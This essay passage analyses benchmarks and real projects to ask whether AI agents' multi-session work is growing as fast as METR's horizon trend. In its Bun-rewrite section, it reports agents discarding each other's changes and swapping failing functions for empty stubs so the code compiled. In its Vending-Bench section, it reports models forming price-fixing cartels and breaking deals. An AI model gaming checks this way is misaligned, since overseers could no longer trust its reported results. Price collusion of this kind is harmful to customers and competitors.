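A one-time improvement in handovers, however large, raises success but doesn't make the doubling times equal. In the two-rate model, doubling *C* or halving the handover loss delays the slowdown by one doubling of the ordinary horizon, which takes 3.6 months at the November pace. A window 5.25 times as large would delay it by about 8.6 months, and files that hold four fifths of the necessary information would delay it by about 8.4 months. Growth would then slow as before.

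Growing context windows could support an equal doubling time only if the work per session kept growing about tenfold a year. Starting from Astra's window, that would require 10 million usable tokens by late 2027, or an equivalent reduction in tokens per hour. The published efficiency gains are much smaller, except for the 84% reduction from clearing, which can't be repeated on the same text. Project files give even less reason to expect equal growth, since the share of a project that they record depends mostly on the kind of work. That share would keep rising only if agents got steadily better at writing tests and documentation, which would itself be an improvement in note-taking.

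If agents take better notes, the length of multi-day work they can complete should double as quickly as METR's task horizon, provided that handover errors fall as fast as errors within sessions. The BrowseComp results are compatible with this, though they cover only three models and one kind of search. If agents break the work into smaller tasks, growth should be somewhat slower than METR's trend if they keep catching the same share of their mistakes, and equal or faster if they catch a larger share. The case for equal growth therefore depends on agents getting better at taking notes and checking their work, and most of the evidence for progress in either comes from developers' tests of their own models on web searches and games.

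## What do benchmarks with separate sessions show?

Several research groups have tested other companies' models on work spread over many sessions or requests. The tests differ in what has to carry over from one session to the next. In some, an agent answers questions about earlier conversations. In others, it extends a program one request at a time, so its earlier work carries over in the code. For the billing migration, an agent in a recall test would have to say which currency the old invoices use. In a programming test, it would convert another module, and hidden tests would check the result.

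Only two of the benchmarks, MemoryArena and Momento, have tasks that an agent can't do properly without knowing what happened in earlier sessions. Such a task might ask for yearly reports without repeating a currency rule given earlier. These two are therefore the only direct tests of multi-session work, but the others help show where agents go wrong.

### Questions about fifty past sessions

AgingBench, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, mainly tests recall. It generates a history of 50 sessions between a user and an assistant, totaling about 122,000 tokens. In the first eight sessions, the user mentions facts such as a library membership number. Later sessions add facts that could be confused with these, such as the membership numbers of an uncle and a cousin. The agent answers the same questions at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, and a program compares the answers with a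 key.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems in six settings, from meal planning to software development. They also ran agents with the whole history in context. A strong model given the whole history answered 99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of the questions are answerable. The table shows the share of facts that four of OpenAI's smaller models still got right at session 50.

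| What the model has to work from | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 8% | 32% | 79% | 94% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 19% | 18% | 88% | 87% |
| Search over the raw conversations | 58% | 44% | 62% | 62% |
| Notes rewritten to stay within a size limit | 7% | 4% | 6% | 2% |

If *A*₈ and *A*₅₀ are the accuracies at the first and last checkpoints, a steady loss per session would be

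1 − (A₅₀/A₈)^(1/42)

because 42 sessions lie between them. GPT-4o mini with its own notes fell from 48% to 19%, a loss of 2.2% per session. GPT-6 Luna fell from 90% to 87%, or 0.08% per session. With search over the raw conversations, the loss hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.1%. Again, a better model couldn't make up for what the search missed.

The 0.08% figure is very uncertain because a three-point fall is smaller than the usual difference between generated histories. It also measures the loss of a single fact, while a project may depend on dozens. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents do worse when a task implicitly depends on a fact than when someone asks for it.

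Newer models were sometimes worse at keeping notes. When the models rewrote their notes to stay within a size limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost 30% of the facts by session 50, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, had lost 88%. With running summaries, the losses were 22% and 60%. Zhu and colleagues also had Haiku 4.5 maintain the rewritten notes until session 30 and then switched to Haiku 5.5. By session 50, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than when Haiku 4.5 maintained the notes throughout.

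### Programs built over many requests

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 programming tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. Later rounds extend, correct or contradict earlier requests. The files and the agent's conversation persist from round to round, so a whole task is one long session. After every round, automatic tests check all the requirements that still apply. If any test fails, the run ends, and the agent gets no feedback, no chance to repair its code and no credit for the remaining rounds.

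The main score counts a round as passed if any of four attempts gets through it. Shen and colleagues also had agents attempt each round once on its own, starting from correct reference code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% on single rounds and 54.0% on the chained version, GPT-5.5 scored 74.4% and 52.4%, and Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% and 44.0%. Across all the agents, the chained pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10, while the pass rate on single rounds stayed between 52% and 57% from rounds 3 to 8.

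Shen and colleagues conclude that the agents' own accumulated code causes much of the decline. But the scoring rule alone could produce a gap of this size, because an agent that fails one round also gets zero for every later round. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing each round of a nine-round task, and its earlier code never makes later rounds harder. Its chained score would be 33% if its four attempts always failed in the same round and 69% if they failed independently. Opus 4.7's score of 54.0% is between these, so it doesn't show that the model's earlier code made later rounds harder.

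The results allow a rough estimate of the share of tasks lost in each round. With four attempts at each task, Opus 4.7 finished 42.3% of tasks at least once, and Opus 4.6 finished 34.6%. Tasks have 8.7 rounds on average, so these rates correspond to losses of about 9% and 11% per round. The losses would be higher with a single attempt at each task.

Agents did much better when the requirements were in project documents, such as a specification or a file of instructions for agents. The average chained score was 50.1% on these tasks and about 21% on tasks where the requirements came through conversation. Only four of the 26 tasks used project documents, and people had written those documents. But if the difference is real, accurate notes help even an agent that still has the whole conversation in context.

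*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer chains. An agent builds a server that stores and returns data, then receives 100 requests to change it, and the program can grow to 6,000 lines. The score is the number of requests the agent handles before it fails. Sobal and colleagues compare this to programming sessions with dozens or hundreds of requests, so the test also seems closer to one long session than to a hundred separate ones.

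Amazon Science's published code, *StaminaBench*, runs tests after each request and returns any failures to the agent so it can try again. Without this feedback or retries, every model failed within five or six requests, according to a blog post about the benchmark, also called *StaminaBench* (2026). If the risk of failure was the same for each request, it was at least one in six.

### Code handed on without notes

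*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) tests agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request opens a new conversation, which clears the agent's context. The agent gets a specification and the code left from the previous request, but no notes, and it isn't told that the request is part of a chain. Hidden tests check each result, and the next request follows even if the tests fail.

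On average, the ten models completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time. But at the end of a chain of requests, the program passed all its tests in only 51% of attempts. In 39% of attempts, every request succeeded at its own step and no later change broke earlier work.

Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether agents did worse because they were building on their own code or because that code contained mistakes. They gave agents the same request starting from the original developers' code, correct code written by the agent, or code in which the agent had made an undetected mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on the developers' code and 95.9% on its own correct code. For Opus 5, the figures were 94.8% and 91.2%, and the difference was below four percentage points for every model tested this way. Requests failed about twice as often on code with an undetected mistake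 as on clean code. After three or more failed requests, Opus 5's success rate fell to 61.1%.

When software has a full specification at every step, the handover itself lowers scores by at most a few points if the earlier work is correct. Agents lose much more by building on mistakes they haven't noticed, and they are poor at noticing them. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling the models only that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But some repairs broke other tests, and the share of chains with a broken test rose by 3 to 9 points.

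The chance of failing a request was between 3% and 6%, depending on the model, and didn't fall as the chain went on. This is surprising because some chains are much harder than others: on the first attempt, 16% were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. Chains that reach request 15 without a failure should be mostly the easier ones, so the risk among them should be lower. If the reported rate covers only chains with no earlier failure, as the way it compounds suggests, the risk within a typical chain must be rising. Zhao's analysis of METR's data also suggested that risk rises, but here the reason may be that later requests are harder.

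None of these programming tests includes a fact like the rule about Canadian dollars, which an agent learns in one session and can't find in a later request or in the code.

### MemoryArena

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such dependencies into 701 tasks, which average about seven sessions each. When a session ends, the agent loses the conversation. A memory system selects information to store and adds some of it to the agent's instructions at the start of the next session.

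In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products in six sessions. He et al. used product descriptions to work out which items fit together, such as a television and a stand wide enough to hold it. In each session, the agent chooses among five options. Two don't fit the earlier purchases, two fit but have the wrong price or rating, and one is correct. People checked every chain of products.

The travel tasks begin with a finished itinerary for one person. Five to eight others then join, one per session, with requests that refer to the existing plans. One traveller might want dinner with Rebecca on the second day, and another might want a hotel rated higher than hers. The researchers chose the requests so that only one plan satisfies them all.

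For web search, He and colleagues took difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus, removed those that an agent could answer in one go, and split each remaining question into parts that add one condition at a time. For mathematics and physics, senior PhD-level specialists broke the main result of a research paper into a series of smaller results, each of which may be needed to derive later ones.

The main comparison tests GPT-5-mini with each of nine memory systems and with the whole history in context. In five of the systems, including Letta's and Mem0's, a model extracts or rewrites what is worth keeping. The other four search an archive of the earlier sessions. The table gives the average for each group.

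| Task and measure | Whole history | Rewritten memory | Archive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, correct purchases | 58% | 41% | 54% |
| Travel, wishes satisfied | 52% | 24% | 49% |
| Web search, correct final answers | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| Mathematics, correct final answers | 21% | 16% | 23% |
| Physics, correct final answers | 50% | 33% | 48% |

Agents rarely completed a whole shopping task, and none completed a group travel itinerary. GPT-5-mini bought a correct set of six products 1% of the time when given the whole history, and never with any memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the whole history, made 79% of its purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the sets. If the six purchases had been independent and equally difficult, it would have completed about 24%. Lower success rates in later sessions would explain part of the difference.

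The shopping results give an estimate of the loss per handover, since the agent does the same work with and without its history. Suppose each handover removes a share *e* of the chance of making the next purchase correctly. Over six sessions, the average success rate relative to a run with the whole history is then

(1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)² + … + (1 − e)⁵) / 6

For rewritten memory, this ratio is 41/58, a loss of about 14% per handover. For archive search, it is 54/58, a loss of about 3%. The calculation assumes losses compound evenly. It also measures the chance of getting one purchase right, which isn't quite the same as the added chance of failing the whole task.

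One failure closely resembles the missing currency rule. An agent bought a compact soundbar in its second session. In the third, it needed a wall mount for the television, and the instructions ruled out low-profile mounts for compact soundbars. Keyword search didn't retrieve the detail that the soundbar was compact, so the agent bought a low-profile mount. When the same model had the whole history, it bought a mount that fitted.

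Lost notes explain only part of the poor results, however. Agents with the whole history in context also did worse on wishes that depended on a longer chain of earlier decisions. They satisfied 48% of travel wishes with no such dependency, 29% with one link, 21% with two, 18% with three and 15% with four. He and colleagues counted only cases where the earlier decisions in the chain were correct. On average, the rate fell by 25% of its previous value with each added link.

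He and colleagues also gave agents the correct results of all earlier sessions and a short account of how to reach them. This raised success from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in web search, from 1% to about 3% in shopping and from 0% to 5% in travel. Even with these almost ideal notes, agents failed most of the tasks because the individual sessions were too hard for them. The loss per handover is therefore difficult to measure from whole-task success, because an agent that completes only 1% of tasks without handovers can't do much worse with them.

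Web search was the only task in which every group of memory systems did clearly better than keeping the whole history in context. Its earlier sessions produce more than 120,000 tokens of text, which long-context agents handled badly, so starting fresh with selected notes may have helped. But the final session repeats the full original question, so an agent could answer it without remembering anything. With keyword search, GPT-5-mini gave the correct final answer to 28% of the questions despite answering only 9% of the parts correctly.

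Some parts also have too many right answers. One chain starts with a request for a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent chose Barack Obama, kept him as its candidate through the following sessions and gave him as its final answer with 95% confidence. Its memory worked, but it preserved a guess made before the agent knew most of the conditions.

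### Momento

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests customer service agents on 161 tasks, such as making reservations and placing orders. A returning customer, played by another language model, may refer to something from an earlier visit, change a preference or resume an unfinished request. The agent searches a database of past session summaries and then uses tools to act. People role-played the earlier sessions in advance, so the agent mostly works from a prepared history instead of dealing with its own earlier mistakes.

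A run succeeds only if the final state of the service's database is right, the reply answers the customer and the agent has called the right tools in the right order. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best of the five models, succeeded in all three runs on 48% of the tasks, in one or two on 30% and in none on 22%. If the tasks had been equally difficult and the runs independent, a model that solved 78% of the tasks at least once would have solved about 6% in all three runs. The model could reliably do some tasks and not others, as with METR's tasks.

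Agents seldom failed because they had no record of the past. More often, they relied on an old record without checking whether it was still true. For example, they didn't look up which benefits the customer's membership currently includes. Merin and colleagues count a skipped check as a failure even when the booking is correct, so the success rates are lower than the share of customers who would have received what they asked for. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, left the database in the right state 86% of the time.

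Momento's main results don't break down success by number of sessions or include a run with the whole history in context. They therefore don't show how much success falls with each handover, and part of the failure rate may come from ordinary difficulties with the tools.

### Is there a doubling time?

None of these benchmarks yields a doubling time for multi-session work. Calculating one would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks, with task lengths measured in human hours, and no benchmark here provides all of this.

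It is also hard to tell whether models with longer time horizons rank higher in these tests. METR mostly measures frontier models, while the tests of memory mostly used small, cheap ones. The horizons given earlier allow only two comparisons, and neither is conclusive. In EvoCode-Bench, Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, came first on single rounds but third on chained ones. In the test by Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, completed 53% of the chains. It finished behind Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and its score was within the margin of error of the 51% completed by GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model.

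The same test comes closest to showing a trend, because it covers three successive Claude Opus models. If *s* is the share of attempts with no failure in 20 requests, the chance of failure on each request is 1 − s^(1/20). The last column shows how many requests a model would complete without a failure half the time at that rate.

| Model | No failure in 20 requests | Loss per request | Requests at 50% success |
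|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5% | 6.3% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.5% | 3.4% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.8% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 5.3% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.7% | 4.6% | 15 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the number of requests grew 2.2-fold. Anthropic released both models between February and November 2026, so at that rate the number would double in less than eight months. But from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, it grew by only 16%. Any trend drawn from one pair would depend mostly on the choice of company. The loss also combines ordinary mistakes within a request with the effects of the handover, and a request isn't a fixed amount of human work.

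The comparison with METR's trend depends even more on whether the gap between working from notes and working with the whole history closes as models improve. He and colleagues repeated part of their test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than GPT-5-mini. Each cell in the table shows the figure for GPT-5-mini first and Sonnet 4.6 second. The archive search here finds passages with a similar meaning.

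| Task and measure | Whole history | Archive search | Letta's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, correct purchases | 58% → 79% | 55% → 55% | 50% → 48% |
| Travel, wishes satisfied | 52% → 89% | 50% → 42% | 35% → 15% |
| Web search, correct final answers | 6% → 6% | 23% → 27% | 16% → 23% |
| Mathematics, correct final answers | 21% → 37% | 25% → 37% | 11% → 16% |
| Physics, correct final answers | 50% → 40% | 50% → 63% | 45% → 40% |

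In shopping and travel, the stronger model did much better only when it had the whole history. By the earlier formula, the loss per handover in shopping with archive search rose from about 2% to 15%. If successive models behaved like this, work that depends on notes would fall further behind with every generation. In mathematics and physics, though, the stronger model did at least as well with archive search as with the whole history.

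The two models come from different companies and aren't two generations of one model, and there are only 20 physics tasks. In the tests by He and colleagues, agents received the stored text only once, at the start of each session, so they couldn't search for an old detail if they realised halfway through that they needed it.

In AgingBench, the gap narrowed or disappeared when the model managed its own notes. GPT-6 Luna answered 94% of the questions with the whole history and 87% from its notes, and GPT-5.6 Luna did better with notes than without them. But those were direct questions about single facts. Nobody has yet run MemoryArena's shopping or travel tasks on several generations of agents that write and search their own notes, and the two benchmarks suggest opposite results.

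## What has happened in real work that lasts for days?

Since early 2026, developers have published several accounts of agents finishing software projects that would take people months. Each session had to start from what earlier sessions had left behind, so these projects resemble the billing migration more than most benchmarks do. But developers choose which projects to write about. OpenAI and Google have also begun to measure how often agents succeed at ordinary internal tasks, and those results are much less impressive.

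### A C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the agents had no internet access. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system for three families of processors.

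Every session started with an empty context, in a fresh copy of the working environment. The agent chose a task and claimed it by writing a small text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would pick the same one. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file, and the scaffold started a new session. The agents had no coordinator and no other way to communicate. An agent could learn about earlier sessions only from the code, its version history, and the README and progress files that Carlini told the agents to keep up to date. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches, which the code wouldn't show.

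Nearly 2,000 sessions split among 16 agents is about 125 in a row for each. If every handover had the 5% chance of loss assumed in the two-rate model, a chain of 125 would have a 0.16% chance of surviving. For a 50% chance of surviving, the loss rate per handover could be at most about 0.55%. Unless Carlini was extraordinarily lucky, handovers in this project were much safer than in the model, probably because a lost detail usually made a test fail, and a later session could then fix the problem.

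Many sessions also depended little on one another. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was one big task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. Any fault had to come from the files the agents' compiler had built, so different agents could find different bugs. Carlini had split a long task into many short ones, which the agents hadn't managed to do themselves.

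Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback of this kind. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks on every change. The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites. However, it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, and its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations but only partly succeeded, because repairs frequently broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, later reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes his view that it resembles a competent textbook implementation, such as a strong undergraduate team might write.

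Carlini had given earlier models the same job, which allows a rare comparison. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6's compiler could, and METR estimates that Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's. The models rank in the order the trend predicts, but one project can't establish a rate of growth.

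### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026, agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 agents worked at once, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't neutral. He writes that Anthropic's Claude Code now runs on the new version. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet been fully released.

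Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours of work. The agents ran for 11 days. He doesn't give the number of sessions, but the first translation covered 1,448 files. In his trial run, one agent wrote the new version of each file, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. If every file in the first translation also had four separate sessions, this stage alone took about 5,800 sessions.

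These sessions shared two documents. One was a guide to expressing common patterns from the Zig code in Rust, which came out of a three-hour conversation between Sumner and Claude. The other listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Agents checked both for contradictions, and Sumner read them before the translation began. In the billing migration, by contrast, the agent discovers the currency rule during the work, and nobody checks how it writes the rule down.

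Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the instructions for later sessions instead of repairing the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, agents working in the same folder began hiding and discarding each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, agents trying to get the code to compile substituted empty functions for the ones that wouldn't. Sumner had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

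Bun already had a test suite that works whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, it has about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version once the suite passed on all six platforms, without skipping or deleting any tests. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which he says his team has fixed.

One of them was a failed handover. Bun keeps a list of long file names and extends it in blocks when it fills up. The translated code used a placeholder block size of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. No later session supplied it before the merge. The maximum number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. The comment was accurate and right beside the relevant line, but no failing test drew an agent's attention to it.

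### Why successes don't give a success rate

Nobody knows how many similar projects failed, because developers have little reason to write about failures. Ten published successes could come from 12 attempts, a success rate of 83%, or from 200 attempts, a rate of 5%.

It is also unclear what should count as a failure. When Sumner's agents emptied functions to make their code compile, he changed an instruction and carried on, but METR would have failed the run. Sumner's project is therefore evidence of what agents can do with an expert watching them. In the two-rate model, such an expert lowers the handover loss by catching errors that the agents would have passed on.

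Both projects were also unusually easy to check. C compilers can be tested with public test suites and compared with other established compilers, and Bun had its own tests. The company with the billing migration may have nothing comparable for its yearly totals. METR also wouldn't count the Bun port as a 6,000-hour task, since many people could have translated the files in parallel. On METR's curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at an indivisible task of that length about 2% of the time. The port doesn't contradict this figure, because Sumner could divide the work and test the pieces.

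Even so, these few successes show that agents can get through more than a hundred handovers in a row if tests expose most of the mistakes. We still don't know how often they do, or whether they could when a missing fact leads to a wrong result that looks plausible.

### A simulated year in business

A benchmark avoids the problem of unpublished failures by fixing the number of runs in advance. In Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model's headline figure is an average over five runs.

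An unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, describes the setup in more detail. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The context holds only 69,000 tokens, and the scaffold trims it automatically, but the agent can write notes and set reminders. The output of one run would fill this context about 870 to 1,450 times, although much of it may be reasoning that the scaffold never keeps. If the agent agrees a price with a supplier in March and needs it in June, it will probably depend on a note or other record.

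Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, much more than models were earning when Gemini 3 Pro had just overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results since then don't form a clear series. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an August test in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance can't be compared with scores from runs without competitors, especially as the models also tried to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. According to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. If that is accurate, progress hasn't been steady from one model to the next.

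Even a consistent series of scores would be hard to compare with METR's trend, because a simulated year isn't equivalent to a year of human work and a bank balance isn't a pass-or-fail result. The balance depends on negotiation and arithmetic as well as notes, so measuring what the notes contribute would require running the same model with and without them.

### Five days on one problem

Some long projects have no set end point because the aim is to keep improving something. For these projects, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

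METR tried this out on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two of the most active contributors, and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, METR put the human cost of a 1% improvement at about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, this is roughly $2,500. If an agent has gained *g* per cent after spending *x* dollars, its expenditure horizon is the point where

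g(x) = x / 2,500

Six models worked on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR remeasured it, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, which would pay for 22 hours of human work. Its total gain was about 1.5%, worth around $3,750 of human labour.

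The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of that labour. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if people can achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The agents wasted computing power, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a more efficient scaffold would change the horizons dramatically or raise the maximum gains.

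The agents may have gained little from their later efforts because they forgot what they had tried, or because they had run out of ideas. Either could explain why GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly with different combinations of the same few settings. In METR's model of such work, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so their gains level off even if they remember everything. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

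The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect included these models in 153 runs on a related contest. That contest concerns only the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the model being trained. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's score after 24 hours and its best score. The published percentages imply a starting score of about 3,290 and a target of 2,600. The table shows how much of the gap between those two scores each model closed.

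| Model | After 24 hours | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% |

All four models made substantial progress after the first day, so runs longer than a day were still worthwhile. But newer models didn't consistently make a larger share of their progress then. Opus 4.8 made about 60% of its gain after the first day, Fable 5 half and Opus 5 a third. These are the best results from many runs in different scaffolds, so a typical run would do worse.

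### Everyday tasks at OpenAI and Google

Company logs have an advantage over published projects because they include failures. In September 2026, OpenAI described an AI classifier that reads records of researchers' work with agents, estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The company updated its figures in November. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded on their own at these rates:

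| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve predicts that an agent with a 40-hour horizon and b = 0.8 would succeed on 89% of tasks that take about 2.8 hours and 83% of tasks that take about 5.7 hours, the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale. Human help makes a considerable difference. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

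These rates also give a rough estimate of how fast the internal horizon is growing. Under METR's formula, the odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^b, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^b. In October, the odds fell from 0.85 to 0.54 between the two ranges, a factor of 1.58, so b = 0.66. The same calculation gives b = 1.0 for March.

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
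|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they concern tasks much shorter than those tested. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

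Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also distort the growth rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language press account, reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. If agents always succeeded at 50% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 40% to 91% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, and researchers may instead have shifted toward harder tasks. In September, OpenAI found that they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

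Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on Google's internal tasks at about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam compares these internal horizons with benchmark horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that charts like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated benchmark trend.

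Naam estimated the 9-hour horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. He used a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The latest measured value he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so his estimate is a little over one doubling beyond it. If the estimate were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the gap for OpenAI would be between 17-fold and 66-fold, so an error of that size wouldn't remove it.

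Whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. At 80%, the rough calculation above supports Naam, but Kwa's warning that METR's 80% horizons are very sensitive to failures on short tasks applies here too. At 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 18 times shorter than the 40 hours from METR's latest tests, but its doubling time of five months isn't far from METR's 3.6 months, given the uncertainty in both.

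A defender of METR's chart could reply that the two sides measure human time differently. METR's task lengths are for a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI may be estimating the time needed by a researcher who knows the project. On METR's software issues, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project. Applying that ratio to OpenAI's tasks would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam accepts that expertise could explain up to a tenfold difference, but considers the remaining gap too large to dismiss. The reply depends on whose time the classifier estimates, which OpenAI describes only as the time a human would take.

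### What the logs reveal about the causes

Handovers between an agent's sessions are unlikely to explain most of the gap. A 16-minute task will normally fit into one session, and many tasks of two to four hours probably do too. Yet agents' success rate in October was only 52% of the rate METR's curve predicts for tasks of two to four hours, and 42% for tasks twice as long. Even if handovers caused all of the difference between 52% and 42%, something else must have caused the much larger shortfall on the shorter tasks.

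Missing context and vague goals fit this pattern better, because they can cause failure on a task of any length. Epoch AI used email as an example in an essay written when Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it may lack information about what the sender discussed with a colleague last week or whether the sender wants the job on offer. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they include everything the agent needs.

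Failures of this kind shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent is certain to fail 19% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, and METR's curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours describes the rest. The 50% horizon over all tasks falls from 40 hours to 22, but the 80% horizon falls from 7 hours to about 10 minutes. A gap as large as Naam's could arise at the 80% level even if agents did most tasks as well as METR predicts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents would then succeed on 72% of OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours instead of 46%.

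Weak judgement is harder to assess. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Analysis succeeded more often than that coding, which might suggest that judgement isn't the main obstacle. But a flawed analysis can pass as a success more easily than code that doesn't run, and the tasks in each category may differ in length. OpenAI's researchers also reported that work that looked complete sometimes needed substantial correction.

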